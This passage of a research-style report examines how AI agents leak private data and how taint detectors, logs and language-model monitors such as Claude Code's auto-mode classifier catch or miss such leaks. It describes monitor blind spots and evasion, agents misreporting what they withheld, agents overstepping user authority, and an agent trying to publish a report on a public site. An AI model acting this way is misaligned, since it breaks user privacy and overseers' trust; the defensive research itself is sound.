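Security teams have long used similar traps. *PHANTOM* (2026) credits Spitzner with formalising the "honeytoken", a fake account, file, database record or credential that nobody has an honest reason to use. The online service Canarytokens puts web links in documents to trigger an alert when someone opens the file. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) points out that such alerts fail when a service strips out active content. It also notes that marks tied to formatting usually disappear when software extracts the plain text, as it often does for a language model.

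NeuroTaint's canary is plain text, so it survives extraction, and a match is almost certainly not a coincidence. But an agent that rewrites a record has no reason to keep a meaningless code, so neither the paraphrase nor the summary of Reyes's record would contain it. Cai and colleagues argue that a canary at the end of a document survives summaries that cut off the end, but such a summary would remove the canary too. The canary also has to be in the data before the agent reads it, so an auditor who arrives later can't use this test.

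Canaries suit credentials better. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) describes a prototype in which the tool software holds the real credentials and the model's context contains only fakes. Any fake in the agent's output therefore signals a leak without exposing a real password. The design doesn't cover credentials passed in tool-call arguments, which is a serious gap for an agent with an email tool.

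The second test looks for partial copying. It finds the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of items that appears in both texts in the same order, and divides its length by that of the shorter text:

$$\sigma_2 = \frac{|\text{LCS}(d_{\text{src}}, d_{\text{sink}})|}{\min(|d_{\text{src}}|, |d_{\text{sink}}|)}$$

NeuroTaint reports a match at 0.15 or above. A subsequence may skip items, but Cai and colleagues also describe the test as measuring "contiguous" overlap, which would require an unbroken run. The choice makes a large difference, so the table applies both versions to the notes about Reyes, counting in words and treating "Dana's" as "Dana".

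| Note | With gaps | Unbroken run | Match at 0.15? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct note | 4/12 = 0.33 | 3/12 = 0.25 | Both versions |
| Copied row | 13/13 = 1.00 | 13/13 = 1.00 | Both versions |
| Paraphrase | 3/13 = 0.23 | 1/13 = 0.08 | Only with gaps |
| Summary | 3/7 = 0.43 | 1/7 = 0.14 | Only with gaps |
| Inference | 4/13 = 0.31 | 3/13 = 0.23 | Both versions |
| Base64 | 0 | 0 | Neither |

The version of the test that allows gaps catches the paraphrase, but only because both texts contain "Dana", "from" and "March". It would also have caught a note about her birthday party that contained those words. The version that requires an unbroken run misses both the paraphrase and the summary. Both versions flag the correct note.

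The third test compares meanings, using embeddings. Treated as vectors, the embeddings of texts with similar meanings tend to point in similar directions. If $\mathbf{u}$ is the source's vector and $\mathbf{v}$ the sink's, the score is the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles:

$$\sigma_3 = \cos\theta = \frac{\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{v}}{|\mathbf{u}|\,|\mathbf{v}|}$$

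NeuroTaint uses a small open model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and a threshold of 0.60. The threshold is 0.85 for text retrieved from memory, perhaps because a memory search already returns text on the same subject. This test has a reasonable chance of linking "makes no insulin" to "type 1 diabetes", which share no words. The summary, about Dana's medical leave in March, should also score fairly high, but so should the correct note, which is about Dana's absence in the same month.

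A long source can hide a match. If Reyes's full personnel file has thirty pages, one vector for the whole file will say little about her diagnosis. The fourth test therefore splits the source into chunks $c$ of a few sentences each, gives each chunk its own vector $\mathbf{u}_c$, and takes the best match:

$$\sigma_4 = \max_{c} \, \cos(\mathbf{u}_c, \mathbf{v})$$

At least one chunk must pass the similarity threshold, and a separate measure of how much of the text the matches cover must reach 0.10.

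*LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) supports comparing passages instead of whole documents. The researchers looked for the source of each of 71 sentences from a model's answers to ten Chinese-language questions. For 84.5 per cent of the sentences, the best-matching passage scored higher than the whole document. Average similarity was 0.21 for passages and 0.02 for whole documents. Two standard measures of word and character overlap fell below their usual thresholds for nearly every sentence. The 0.21 average is far below NeuroTaint's 0.60, so an auditor can't reuse a threshold across languages and embedding models.

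Hou and colleagues also found that searching too finely reduced accuracy. Comparing each output sentence with every source sentence identified the right type of source only 50 per cent of the time, against 73 per cent when each document was limited to one passage. A web page had thousands of sentences and the user's request two or three, so the page often had the closest match by chance. NeuroTaint's fourth test also uses the maximum score, so a long personnel file is more likely than a short one to produce an accidental match. The 50 and 73 per cent figures are rough, because Hou and colleagues scored answers from three new models against labels they had written for a fourth model's answers.

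### Would the call have happened anyway?

If all four tests find nothing, NeuroTaint checks for implicit influence. It replaces the source's result with a neutral placeholder, such as "No relevant information found", and gives a language model the original and altered histories. The model predicts whether the agent would still have made the same call with the same arguments. If it predicts a change, NeuroTaint raises an alarm and uses the model's stated confidence as the score.

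Only this test could catch the sentence about the first-aid course. It could also catch the Base64 row, since an agent that had never read the record couldn't have produced those characters. But the correct note would fail the test too, because without the record the agent wouldn't have known the leave date and would have written something else.

*AttriGuard* (2026), a defence against prompt injection, addresses this by counting a tool call as driven by outside content only if that content had more influence than the user's task warrants. The manager's request warrants using the leave date but not the diagnosis. An auditor could ask the model the question in those terms, but the answer would depend on the model's judgement of what the task required.

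NeuroTaint's question can also miss a source when the same fact is in two places. Suppose the agent read about Reyes's diabetes in her record and again in an old email. NeuroTaint neutralises one source at a time, and the agent could have used whichever one remained. A model that answered correctly both times would therefore rule out both sources.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reruns the agent instead of relying on the model's prediction of what it would have done. The method restores the exact state before a step, lets the agent decide again and continue to the end, and repeats this many times to see how often the bad outcome recurs. Rerunning an early step also reruns all the later ones, so even an irrelevant early step appears to matter. Shah therefore attributes the outcome to the last step at which deciding again still makes a measurable difference.

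When steps act together, the method averages each step's effect over different combinations of the others. Shah tested this on a simulated run that went wrong only if two steps both went wrong. The method gave those two steps nearly equal shares of the blame, 0.44 and 0.45, and a third step almost none. This averaging should also help with duplicate sources.

Replay has practical limits. Models hosted by a provider can give different answers to identical input, so a rerun may not reproduce the original. The tools have to be simulated because repeating real actions, such as sending an email a hundred times, isn't safe. Shah validated the method on artificial examples with known causes and demonstrated it on a support agent with simulated tools.

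Finding what caused a leak is different from finding whose data leaked. In a case study in *The Why Behind the Action* (2026), text planted in an email made an assistant send a user's Amazon address data to a stranger. The paper's method correctly identified the email and the planted sentence. A company would need this information to prevent another such attack, but to decide whom to notify, it would have to trace whose address was sent.

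### Results on TaintBench

NeuroTaint's recall of 0.935 and precision of 0.921, cited earlier, come from TaintBench, a benchmark that Cai and colleagues built. Its 400 scenarios cover 20 agent frameworks equally. The 200 harmless scenarios may contain both a source and a sink, but aren't designed to connect them. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini, and a scenario counted as flagged if the detector flagged at least three of five runs.

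The comparison system, FIDES, blocks calls according to the labels on their data. It had a recall of 0.540 and a precision of 0.505. The next table groups the 200 positive scenarios by the evidence needed to find the connection.

| Evidence needed | Scenarios | NeuroTaint found | FIDES found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 15 | 15 (100%) | 9 (60%) |
| Matching text | 45 | 45 (100%) | 36 (80%) |
| Similar meaning | 85 | 75 (88.2%) | 40 (47.1%) |
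| Matching chunks | 15 | 15 (100%) | 6 (40%) |
| Counterfactual question | 40 | 37 (92.5%) | 17 (42.5%) |

Ten of NeuroTaint's 13 misses involved reworded content. In seven of those, the agent had rewritten the text several times, which lowered its similarity to the source below the threshold. In two others, the content had passed between sessions or agents, and one was a deliberate borderline case. The remaining three misses involved implicit influence.

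The 16 false alarms are more revealing.

| Harmless scenarios | Number | NeuroTaint false alarms | FIDES false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source and sink both used, but unconnected | 140 | 1 | 94 |
| Clean runs | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Output on the same topic as the source | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| Output the model could write from general knowledge | 6 | 1 | 3 |

NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14 scenarios in which the output happened to be on the same topic as the source, and only 2 of the other 186. Its false positive rate of 8 per cent therefore depends on how many same-topic cases the benchmark contains. An HR agent writes repeatedly about the same few employees and their absences, so same-topic cases would make up far more than 14 in 200 of its outputs. Precision would also fall if leaks were rarer in practice than in the benchmark.

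NeuroTaint's audit added only 0.25 seconds per unit of work on average, and the counterfactual question used an average of 457 tokens where token counts were available. The audit works on finished runs, so it doesn't slow the agent down.

### How well would these results carry over?

The margin over FIDES overstates NeuroTaint's advantage. FIDES enforces rules rather than recognising content, so in this test any labelled path from a source to a sink counted as an alarm. That explains the 94 false alarms in runs where a source and a sink were both present but unconnected. The 92 misses are harder to explain, because a system that labels everything derived from a source should rarely miss a flow within one session. FIDES raised no alarms in four of the frameworks, which suggests a problem with how it was connected to them. Those four account for 40 of the misses, and without them its recall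 would be 67.5 per cent. On two older benchmarks of unsafe agent behaviour, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, the two systems scored almost identically.

One setting may have inflated NeuroTaint's measured precision. Cai and colleagues raised the similarity threshold from 0.60 to 0.95 for what they call "safe-control policies". If this means the harmless control scenarios, NeuroTaint was less sensitive in the runs where an alarm would have been wrong. An auditor can't adjust the threshold this way, because nobody knows beforehand which runs are harmless. An auditor also has only one log of a real incident, so they can't take a majority vote over five runs.

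The labels describe what each scenario was designed to do, even if the agent didn't do it. NeuroTaint's recall fell to 0.547 with Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent and to 0.521 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Cai and colleagues attribute the drop to stronger models refusing some of the attacks. When an agent refuses, nothing reaches the sink and NeuroTaint correctly reports no leak, but the benchmark still records a miss. The misses therefore include refusals as well as detection failures, so recall with these agents is a poor measure of how well NeuroTaint would trace the leaks that do occur.

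Most of the scenarios involve tracing an attacker's text into a tool call. Some include confidential content, such as the patient note and the revenue forecast, but nobody has measured how well NeuroTaint traces private records that an agent shares by mistake. An attacker's instruction tends to stand out on an ordinary web page, while a diagnosis in a personnel file sits among other text about the same person. Cai and colleagues also left out images and disguised text, such as words with letters swapped for lookalikes from another alphabet.

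In *AgentCIScope*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced confidential data directly in much newer agents. They gave 12 agents 936 tasks across email, calendars, chat and other applications. Each task had a list of details that certain people shouldn't receive. Agents leaked at least one of these details in 32.5 to 94.4 per cent of tasks. These rates are high partly because the researchers kept only tasks in which another agent had already leaked something.

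A language model, given the list of protected details, identified which ones leaked, where each went and at which step. Its findings matched a human annotator's for 95.5 per cent of 157 protected details from 50 tasks. An auditor who knows which details are protected can therefore find leaks in a log fairly reliably, at least for the one agent in that sample.

The software used a simpler rule to trace each leak back to the application it came from. It looked for an earlier tool result that contained either the exact leaked text or at least 66 per cent of its longer words. The language model could recognise both rewritten notes about Reyes as leaks, but this rule would find no source for either. None of the longer words in "Dana's body makes no insulin" appear in her record, and only half of those in the summary do. Guo and colleagues checked the model's judgements against a human's but did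 not check the rule's, so their rates for each source application probably leave out some reworded leaks.

### Review by a stronger model

NeuroTaint reports that data moved from a source to a sink. To determine whether that was a leak, someone still has to decide whether the recipient was entitled to the data.

Cai and colleagues tried having a second model make this decision. It received the 203 scenarios that NeuroTaint had flagged, with the source text, the sink's arguments and a short record of the run, and decided which actions a security filter should block. The table shows the combined system's scores on all 400 scenarios.

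| Reviewer | Real flows blocked (of 200) | Harmless cases blocked (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 126 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 169 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 172 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 179 | 0 |

Claude Opus 4.6 removed all 16 false alarms and discarded only 8 of the 187 real flows. A sensible design is to narrow the search with a small detector, then have a strong model read the few remaining cases.

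However, the reviewers had help they wouldn't get in practice. Their instructions were to pass "topical-overlap" cases, the benchmark's name for the group that produced 14 of the 16 false alarms, and to treat any planted canary as sensitive. The material for each case also included its "flow family". If this was the name used in the results, such as "topical-overlap control", a reviewer could have inferred the answer from it. A fair test would remove these hints and use cases where the same record contains both permitted and forbidden facts.

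### What the log has to contain

An auditor can trace only what was logged, and some logging tools leave out the text of prompts and messages by default. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on tracing agents and sets out what a full record needs. The table applies its main requirements to the handover note.

| What to record | What the auditor could learn |
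|---|---|
| Instructions and policies | Whether the manager asked for medical details |
| Each tool call, with its full arguments and result | What the agent read in the record and what it sent to the contractor |
| Memory writes, updates and retrievals, with their sources | Whether the diagnosis came from an earlier session |
| Messages between agents | Which agent passed the diagnosis on |
| Times, identities, permissions and sensitivity labels | Who could see the data at each step, and whether policy allowed it |
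| Checkpoints and changes to outside systems | Where to restart the run for a replay, and what needs correcting |

More detailed logs are of limited help in tracing a disclosure. Wang and colleagues separate links that software can log directly, such as which tool produced which result, from links that someone must infer. Even a log of every token wouldn't show that the personnel record caused a sentence in the email. To establish that, an auditor would have to replay the run, test the effect of removing the source, or use information-flow tracking. Wang and colleagues recommend logging each step and spending the rest of the budget on the ability to replay runs and on careful human labelling.

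The agent's own explanation is the weakest evidence, because its reasoning trace can cite a document it didn't use or omit a memory it relied on. The shop agent, for example, revealed a customer's risk flags and then recorded that it had withheld them, which would have misled any auditor who trusted its account.

The log must also be safe from tampering. In their survey, Wang and colleagues found no description of a system protecting its traces against later changes. Without such protection, the agent's operator could delete or reorder entries. That matters little to a developer fixing a bug, but a regulator or an employee such as Reyes might not want to rely on a record that the employer can edit.

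### What keeping the log exposes

A log containing all of this is a second copy of everything sensitive the agent has read. Wang and colleagues say it is likely to contain personal data, confidential documents, credentials, tool arguments, reasoning and long-term memories. NeuroTaint also keeps its graph and labels between sessions so it can trace data months later. An employer that used it to protect Reyes's diagnosis would be storing that diagnosis in one more place, possibly for longer than the agent needed it.

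The survey recommends recording less, restricting and encrypting access, removing names, setting deletion dates and showing each auditor only the relevant parts. Several of these measures make the audit harder. If the company deletes logs after 30 days, it can't investigate a complaint that arrives after 60 days. Removing names makes it harder to establish whose record leaked. An auditor who receives only selected entries can't be sure that the missing ones were irrelevant.

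Wang and colleagues suggest a partial solution to the last problem. The company could make a tamper-evident record of the log's structure (its steps, links and order) without revealing the contents, such as anyone's medical details. An outsider could then detect a deleted or rearranged step, but the record wouldn't prove that an inferred link between two steps was correct.

Storing hashes instead of text would protect the contents better, but hashes can only reveal exact copies. NeuroTaint or a reviewing model needs readable versions of both the record and the email to recognise "makes no insulin" as Reyes's diagnosis. Her employer could keep those texts encrypted, with HR holding the key, and decrypt them only when someone reports a leak.

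## How many leaks does a language-model monitor catch?

A language model can review an agent's tool calls before they run, so it could stop the email to Dana Reyes's contractor. Because it responds to the meaning of the text, it may recognise "Dana's body makes no insulin" as a diagnosis without a keyword list or a label. It can also take the recipient into account. One of the best-documented monitors checks the actions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In Anthropic's test, it missed 5.7 per cent of simulated data thefts. In a test by outside researchers, it missed 81 per cent of the actions they thought it should have blocked. The two tests used very different cases, and neither measured accidental leaks from office work.

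### What the monitor receives and returns

A developer decides which parts of the trajectory the monitor receives and writes a policy into the monitor's prompt. For the handover note, the monitor might receive the manager's request and the proposed email, with a rule that outside contractors may learn the dates of an absence but no medical or payment details. The monitor then returns a verdict, or a score that the software compares with a threshold. After an alarm, the software can block the call, hold it for a person to review, or only log it.

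OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes a monitor that scores each tool call against the user's request before the call runs, and the result afterwards. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the example configuration sets the threshold at 0.7. If a user asks about the weather in Tokyo and the tool returns the temperature along with the user's bank balance, the reviewing model should give the result a high score, because the balance is private and unrelated to the weather.

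A lower threshold catches more problems but raises more false alarms. OpenAI tested several models on 1,000 synthetic conversations, half of which contained a misaligned action. When the threshold was set so that GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, caught 80 per cent of these actions, 98.2 per cent of its alarms were correct. When it was set to catch 95 per cent, only 69.5 per cent were correct. Because half the conversations were harmless, the false positive rate works out to about 1.5 per cent at the first threshold and 42 per cent at the second. GPT-4.1 mini, the default, caught 98.6 per cent with a false positive rate of 1 per cent. The published example is easy to spot, though: an agent that should schedule a meeting also looks up the user's bank accounts. Reyes's diagnosis is much more closely related to a note about her absence, so that leak may be harder to detect.

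Each check also delays the agent. GPT-4.1 mini typically took 1.5 seconds and GPT-5 took 4, so 200 checks would add about 5 minutes with GPT-4.1 mini and 13 with GPT-5.

### A weaker model checking a stronger one

In trusted monitoring, a model that people trust, often a weaker one, reviews the work of a more capable model that they don't trust. People trust the weaker model partly because it is less able to pursue an aim of its own unnoticed. Older models have also usually had more testing. A second copy of the agent would understand the work better, but it would probably share the agent's blind spots and might share any hidden aim the agent had.

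The reviewer also has an easier job, since it only judges one email while the agent must complete the whole task. But it may misunderstand an unfamiliar command that the stronger model wrote. For accidental leaks, a company may choose a smaller reviewer mainly because it is cheap and fast.

### How auto mode decides

Claude Code writes and runs software on a user's computer. In its manual mode, it asks the user before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users approved 93 per cent of these requests and over time stopped paying close attention to them. In auto mode, a language model called the transcript classifier decides whether to allow these actions instead. In March 2026 the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so when the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, a less capable model was checking a more capable one. Auto mode has since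 become the default on every plan (*Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, 2026).

Some actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code lets the agent read and search files, and edit files inside the project folder, without a check. Users can also exempt particular commands. The classifier reviews the rest, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools, so it would normally review an email.

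For each review, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's reasoning, its other prose and everything the tools returned. In the Reyes example, the classifier would receive the manager's request, the call that opened the personnel record and the full text of the email, but not the record itself.

Most of the classifier's prompt is the same for every user. It contains instructions to judge a command by its real effect and to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user approves it. A company can specify which repositories and services count as its own, what to block and which exceptions to allow. By default, the classifier trusts only the code repository the agent is working in. More than twenty default rules describe what to block, including sending internal data outside.

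Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes later changes that made the policy more specific about leaks, with rules on where secrets and confidential information may go. Before the agent uploads code, the classifier now also receives information on whether the destination is public, private or trusted. This brings the monitoring closer to contextual integrity, because the same upload can be routine in one repository and a leak in another. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

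The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter outputs yes or no as a single token and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags the call, a reasoning stage reviews the same material step by step and makes the final decision. The agent then receives the reason for any denial and an instruction to find a safer approach. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user to take over. If no user is present, it ends the run.

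When one agent delegates a task to another, its instruction replaces the user's message in the second agent's transcript, so even an improper task looks authorised. The classifier therefore separately reviews the task at handover and the second agent's actions once that agent finishes. The final review can only add a warning, which would be too late if the second agent had already emailed Reyes's contractor.

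### Fewer false alarms, more misses

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' work, 1,000 synthetic attempts at exfiltration (sending data out without permission) and 52 "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but did more than the user had authorised.

| | Harmless real calls blocked | Synthetic exfiltration missed | Real overeager actions missed |
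|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 1.8% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 5.7% | 17% |

The reasoning stage reviews only the calls that the filter flagged, so it can cancel an alarm but can't add one. Let $f_1$ be the share of harmless calls that the filter flags, and $f_2$ the share of those that the reasoning stage also flags. Let $m_1$ be the share of dangerous calls that the filter passes, and $m_2$ the share of the remaining dangerous calls that the reasoning stage releases. Then

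$$\text{false positive rate} = f_1 f_2 \qquad \text{miss rate} = m_1 + (1 - m_1)\,m_2$$

Out of 10,000 harmless calls, the filter would flag 850 and the reasoning stage would release about 810 of them, leaving 40 false alarms. Out of 1,000 exfiltration attempts, the monitor missed 57, of which the filter missed 18 and the reasoning stage released 39. Reasoning gives the classifier more chances to find an innocent explanation for a call, which helps it clear false alarms but also leads it to release some real attempts.

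This is probably a good trade for a coding agent. In a session with 200 checked calls, the filter alone would block about 17 harmless ones. With both stages, the expected number is 0.8, and the agent usually has to retry only once after each false alarm. A company that mainly fears leaks could use the filter alone for calls that send data outside and both stages for everything else.

Of the three tests, the exfiltration test is the closest to a leak test. It includes sending sensitive data to a web address, pushing code to an untrusted repository and putting passwords in links, often in disguise. However, these actions look like theft, unlike a leak in a handover note to a contractor, which looks like normal work.

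The overeager actions came from real attempts to help, but they include deletions and other damage as well as disclosures. The 17 per cent miss rate is imprecise because it is based on only 52 cases. If it represents nine misses, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 9 to 30 per cent. The cases came from sessions where an employee denied the action or someone flagged it later, so the test leaves out actions that nobody noticed.

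In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged what the user had authorised. One user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), which didn't authorise it to overwrite the project's history. Similarly, if a manager says "tell her whatever she needs to cover for Dana", the classifier might identify the diagnosis as sensitive but still treat the instruction as permission to send it.

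Outside researchers have also got past the classifier, and it still missed some of their attacks after Anthropic strengthened it.

### People caught far fewer

A monitor that misses 17 per cent of overeager actions may still be better than the person it replaces. Anthropic compared the two in a study with 1,053 paid professional testers. In each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and the researchers recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring. Auto mode reviewed the same commands, and the following table is derived from the results.

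| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Auto mode caught 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, while the testers caught 13.6 per cent. The testers blocked about 17 per cent early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Adding a tester's review to auto mode would have caught six more commands, raising the detection rate to 89.6 per cent.

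This is strong evidence against relying on a stream of approval requests, but weaker evidence about careful reviewers, because the testers worked in a prepared environment where a mistake couldn't damage anything of their own. People also pay more attention to some requests than others. Claude Code users reject 3 per cent of permission requests but 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval. An HR officer who receives two held emails a week may do much better than a tester on their fiftieth request. The study also didn't compare how often people and auto mode block harmless commands.

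Anthropic found a smaller gap in real use. Among sessions its safety system had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

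### The test with 81 per cent misses

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on requests where the user's aim was clear but the limits of the agent's authority were not. They wrote 128 prompts about four kinds of maintenance: cleaning up code branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old build files. The prompts varied in how precisely they named the target, how much an error could affect and how risky the action was.

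The agents took 253 actions that changed something. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, Claude Opus judged which of these actions auto mode should have blocked, and people checked its judgements. The published totals and rates imply these counts.

| | Unauthorised, blocked | Unauthorised, missed | Authorised, blocked | Authorised, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
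| Reviewed by the classifier | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 |
| Never reviewed | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 |
| All 253 actions | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 |

The 81 per cent miss rate is 115 out of 142 unauthorised actions. The classifier never reviewed 51 of those 115 because they were edits to files inside the project. When the usual command for deleting old build files was unavailable, for example, agents often edited the files that recorded them. Anthropic deliberately exempts such edits, partly because developers can review them through version control. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) ran its tests on Claude Code version 2.1.288, which still skipped the classifier for these edits.

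This gap in coverage explains only part of the result, because the classifier also missed 64 of the 91 unauthorised actions it did review (70.3 per cent). It blocked 31.9 per cent of the authorised actions it reviewed, compared with 0.4 per cent of harmless calls in Anthropic's test.

The two tests also define a miss differently. Anthropic's test used overeager actions that somebody had objected to in real work. Ji and colleagues designed ambiguous situations and counted every action that their judge considered outside the user's authority. They attribute the higher rate to this different workload and say it doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17 per cent.

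Neither figure measures how often data leaks, and none of the four kinds of maintenance involved disclosing data. The 70.3 per cent is still a reason for concern about office agents, because their users rarely spell out which facts the agent may share. A useful leak test would send the same sentence about Reyes's diabetes to the first-aid officer and to the contractor. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests agents' actions in general this way, keeping the operation fixed and changing only the authorisation.

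The exemption for project files is less serious for leaks than for deletions, because writing a secret into a local file doesn't disclose it. The leak occurs when the agent uploads the file, and the classifier can review that step. The classifier doesn't receive file contents, but if the agent typed the secret into the file, the earlier tool call would contain it. If the agent copied a whole file by name, the classifier would have only the name.

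### Guard models and tool calls

Auto mode uses a general-purpose model with a long policy. Companies can also use guard models, which are trained specifically to classify text as safe or unsafe. *TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 7 guard models with 13 general-purpose models.

The benchmark starts with runs in which an agent used its tools correctly. A program then inserted a fault into each run and cut the run off there, so that the monitor had to judge the faulty call before it took effect. There are 12 kinds of fault, with 90 examples of each. In three of the kinds, the agent passes a user's personal details, an API key or internal data to a tool that doesn't need it, such as a weather service.

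The table shows how often some of the monitors flagged these leaks and how often they flagged harmless runs. These monitors' prompts listed the risks to look for and asked for a verdict of safe or unsafe.

| Monitor | Type | Personal details | API key | Internal data | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 100% | 100% | 100% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | General | 98.9% | 100% | 100% | 50.0% |
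| gpt-oss-120b | General | 97.8% | 100% | 100% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | General | 100% | 100% | 95.6% | 32.9% |
| AWS Bedrock | Guard | 42.3% | 33.3% | 44.4% | 36.0% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | Guard | 88.9% | 37.0% | 35.8% | 13.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Guard | 100% | 81.9% | 1.2% | 3.7% |

The general models caught almost every leak but also flagged between a third and four-fifths of the harmless runs. Gemini 3 Flash's perfect score is therefore not very impressive, since a monitor that flagged every run would match it. Llama Guard flagged far fewer runs. It caught every leak of personal details but missed nearly all the leaks of internal data, possibly because such data, like a system's settings, doesn't look sensitive out of context.

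Some models did much better when asked a different question. Qwen3 14B flagged 90 per cent of the harmless runs when it had to answer safe or unsafe, but only 16 per cent when it had to choose between "benign" and four categories of risk. With the categories, it correctly classified 96 per cent of personal-detail leaks, 80 per cent of API-key leaks and 48 per cent of internal-data leaks. Its real detection rates may be higher, because a wrong risk category counts as an error but would still raise an alarm. A developer could easily ask the monitor which rule, if any, an email breaks instead of whether the email is safe.

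Chen and colleagues also compared the models' TraceSafe scores with their results on other benchmarks. Success on TraceSafe had a correlation of about 0.8 with skill at reading structured data, but almost none with resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). Tool calls consist largely of nested fields and values, which a model has to parse before it can notice that a password is in the wrong field.

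*StepGuard* (2026) also found that guard models performed poorly on agents' trajectories. It tested three of them on three benchmarks and reported average F1 scores of 15.7, 19.1 and 33.1 out of 100. F1 combines recall and precision, so a monitor scores badly if either is low.

The leaks in TraceSafe are simpler than many real ones. Chen and colleagues chose tools with no plausible need for the data, so that everyone would agree on the right answer. A contractor does need some information about Reyes's absence, so a monitor that catches an API key being sent to a weather service may still let through a remark about her blood-sugar checks. Each leak also happens in a single call, which makes it easier to catch than one spread over several steps.

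### AlignmentCheck reads the reasoning

Meta took almost the opposite approach to Anthropic with AlignmentCheck, part of its open-source LlamaFirewall toolkit. According to Meta's *AlignmentCheck*, the monitor compares the agent's whole trace, including its reasoning, with the user's stated goal. Its prompt contains a few worked examples. If the agent begins to pursue a different goal, LlamaFirewall stops it. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) calls this check "still experimental".

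*Cybersecurity for Agents* reports that AlignmentCheck, using the large model Llama 4 Maverick as its reviewer, caught 83 per cent of attacks with a false positive rate of 2.5 per cent. These figures come from Meta's private test set and may not carry over to other data.

Meta designed AlignmentCheck to detect agents that an attacker has hijacked, but an agent that leaks data carelessly is still pursuing the user's goal. An agent that adds Reyes's diagnosis to the handover note is trying to be helpful, so a monitor that only compares its actions with the user's goal could easily approve the email. To catch the leak, the developer would need to add a rule about what the contractor may know.

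### Should a monitor read the reasoning and tool results?

A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning can catch a leak that isn't apparent from the message, such as the advice to plan calls around Reyes's blood-sugar checks. If the reasoning included "she has diabetes, so the contractor should avoid these times", it would show that the advice came from her diagnosis. The monitor might also detect the plan before the agent wrote the email.

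But the reasoning can also mislead the monitor. Anthropic removes the reasoning so that the agent can't persuade the classifier with a claim such as "the user implicitly approved this earlier". A false claim can mislead a monitor even when the agent isn't being deceptive, as the shop agent's report that it had withheld a customer's risk flags could have.

Tool results are more useful for identifying where data came from. A supplier's price looks like any other number unless the monitor knows that it came from a confidential file. Anthropic acknowledges a similar drawback. If an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the job's name in a search or made it up. FlowSeal's checker doesn't have this problem, because it receives the protected records.

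However, tool results can contain an attacker's instructions. Suppose a file tells the agent to send its passwords to a website. A classifier that never receives the file can't be misled by the instruction, and it can still recognise that sending passwords to an outside site is dangerous. Auto mode uses a separate detector to scan tool results for such instructions and warn the agent. In an outside evaluation reported by Anthropic, only 0.09 per cent of prompt injection attacks succeeded against three Claude models without auto mode and none succeeded with it, so the classifier had very few attacks left to stop.

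In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse on the overeager actions when it also received the agent's messages and the tool results. When it received only tool calls, it missed fewer of these actions but blocked others that users had plainly asked for. These results are good evidence for Anthropic's choice in coding, where a dangerous command often looks dangerous by itself. They may not hold for private records, because whether a sentence is a leak can depend on the file it came from.

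Like a detailed log, a monitor that reads everything creates more copies of the secret. After each check, OpenAI's monitor returns a record that includes the original input text, even when the monitor raises no alarm.

A company can avoid part of this problem by giving the monitor facts from ordinary software instead of raw text. The software could report that the agent opened a record restricted to HR and that the email's recipient is outside the company. The monitor could then treat the email as risky without receiving the diagnosis or any text an attacker wrote. Anthropic's check on whether a repository is public works similarly.

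These facts still wouldn't establish whether the email used the restricted fields. The company could add a second monitor that reads the record and the agent's reasoning whenever an agent emails someone outside the company after opening such a record. The second monitor should be able to hold an email but never to approve one that the first had blocked. An attacker or a persuasive agent that fooled it could then send only emails that the first monitor allowed. The company would have to accept more false alarms and keep the second monitor's logs as secure as the personnel file.

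## Can a monitor catch a leak spread over many steps?

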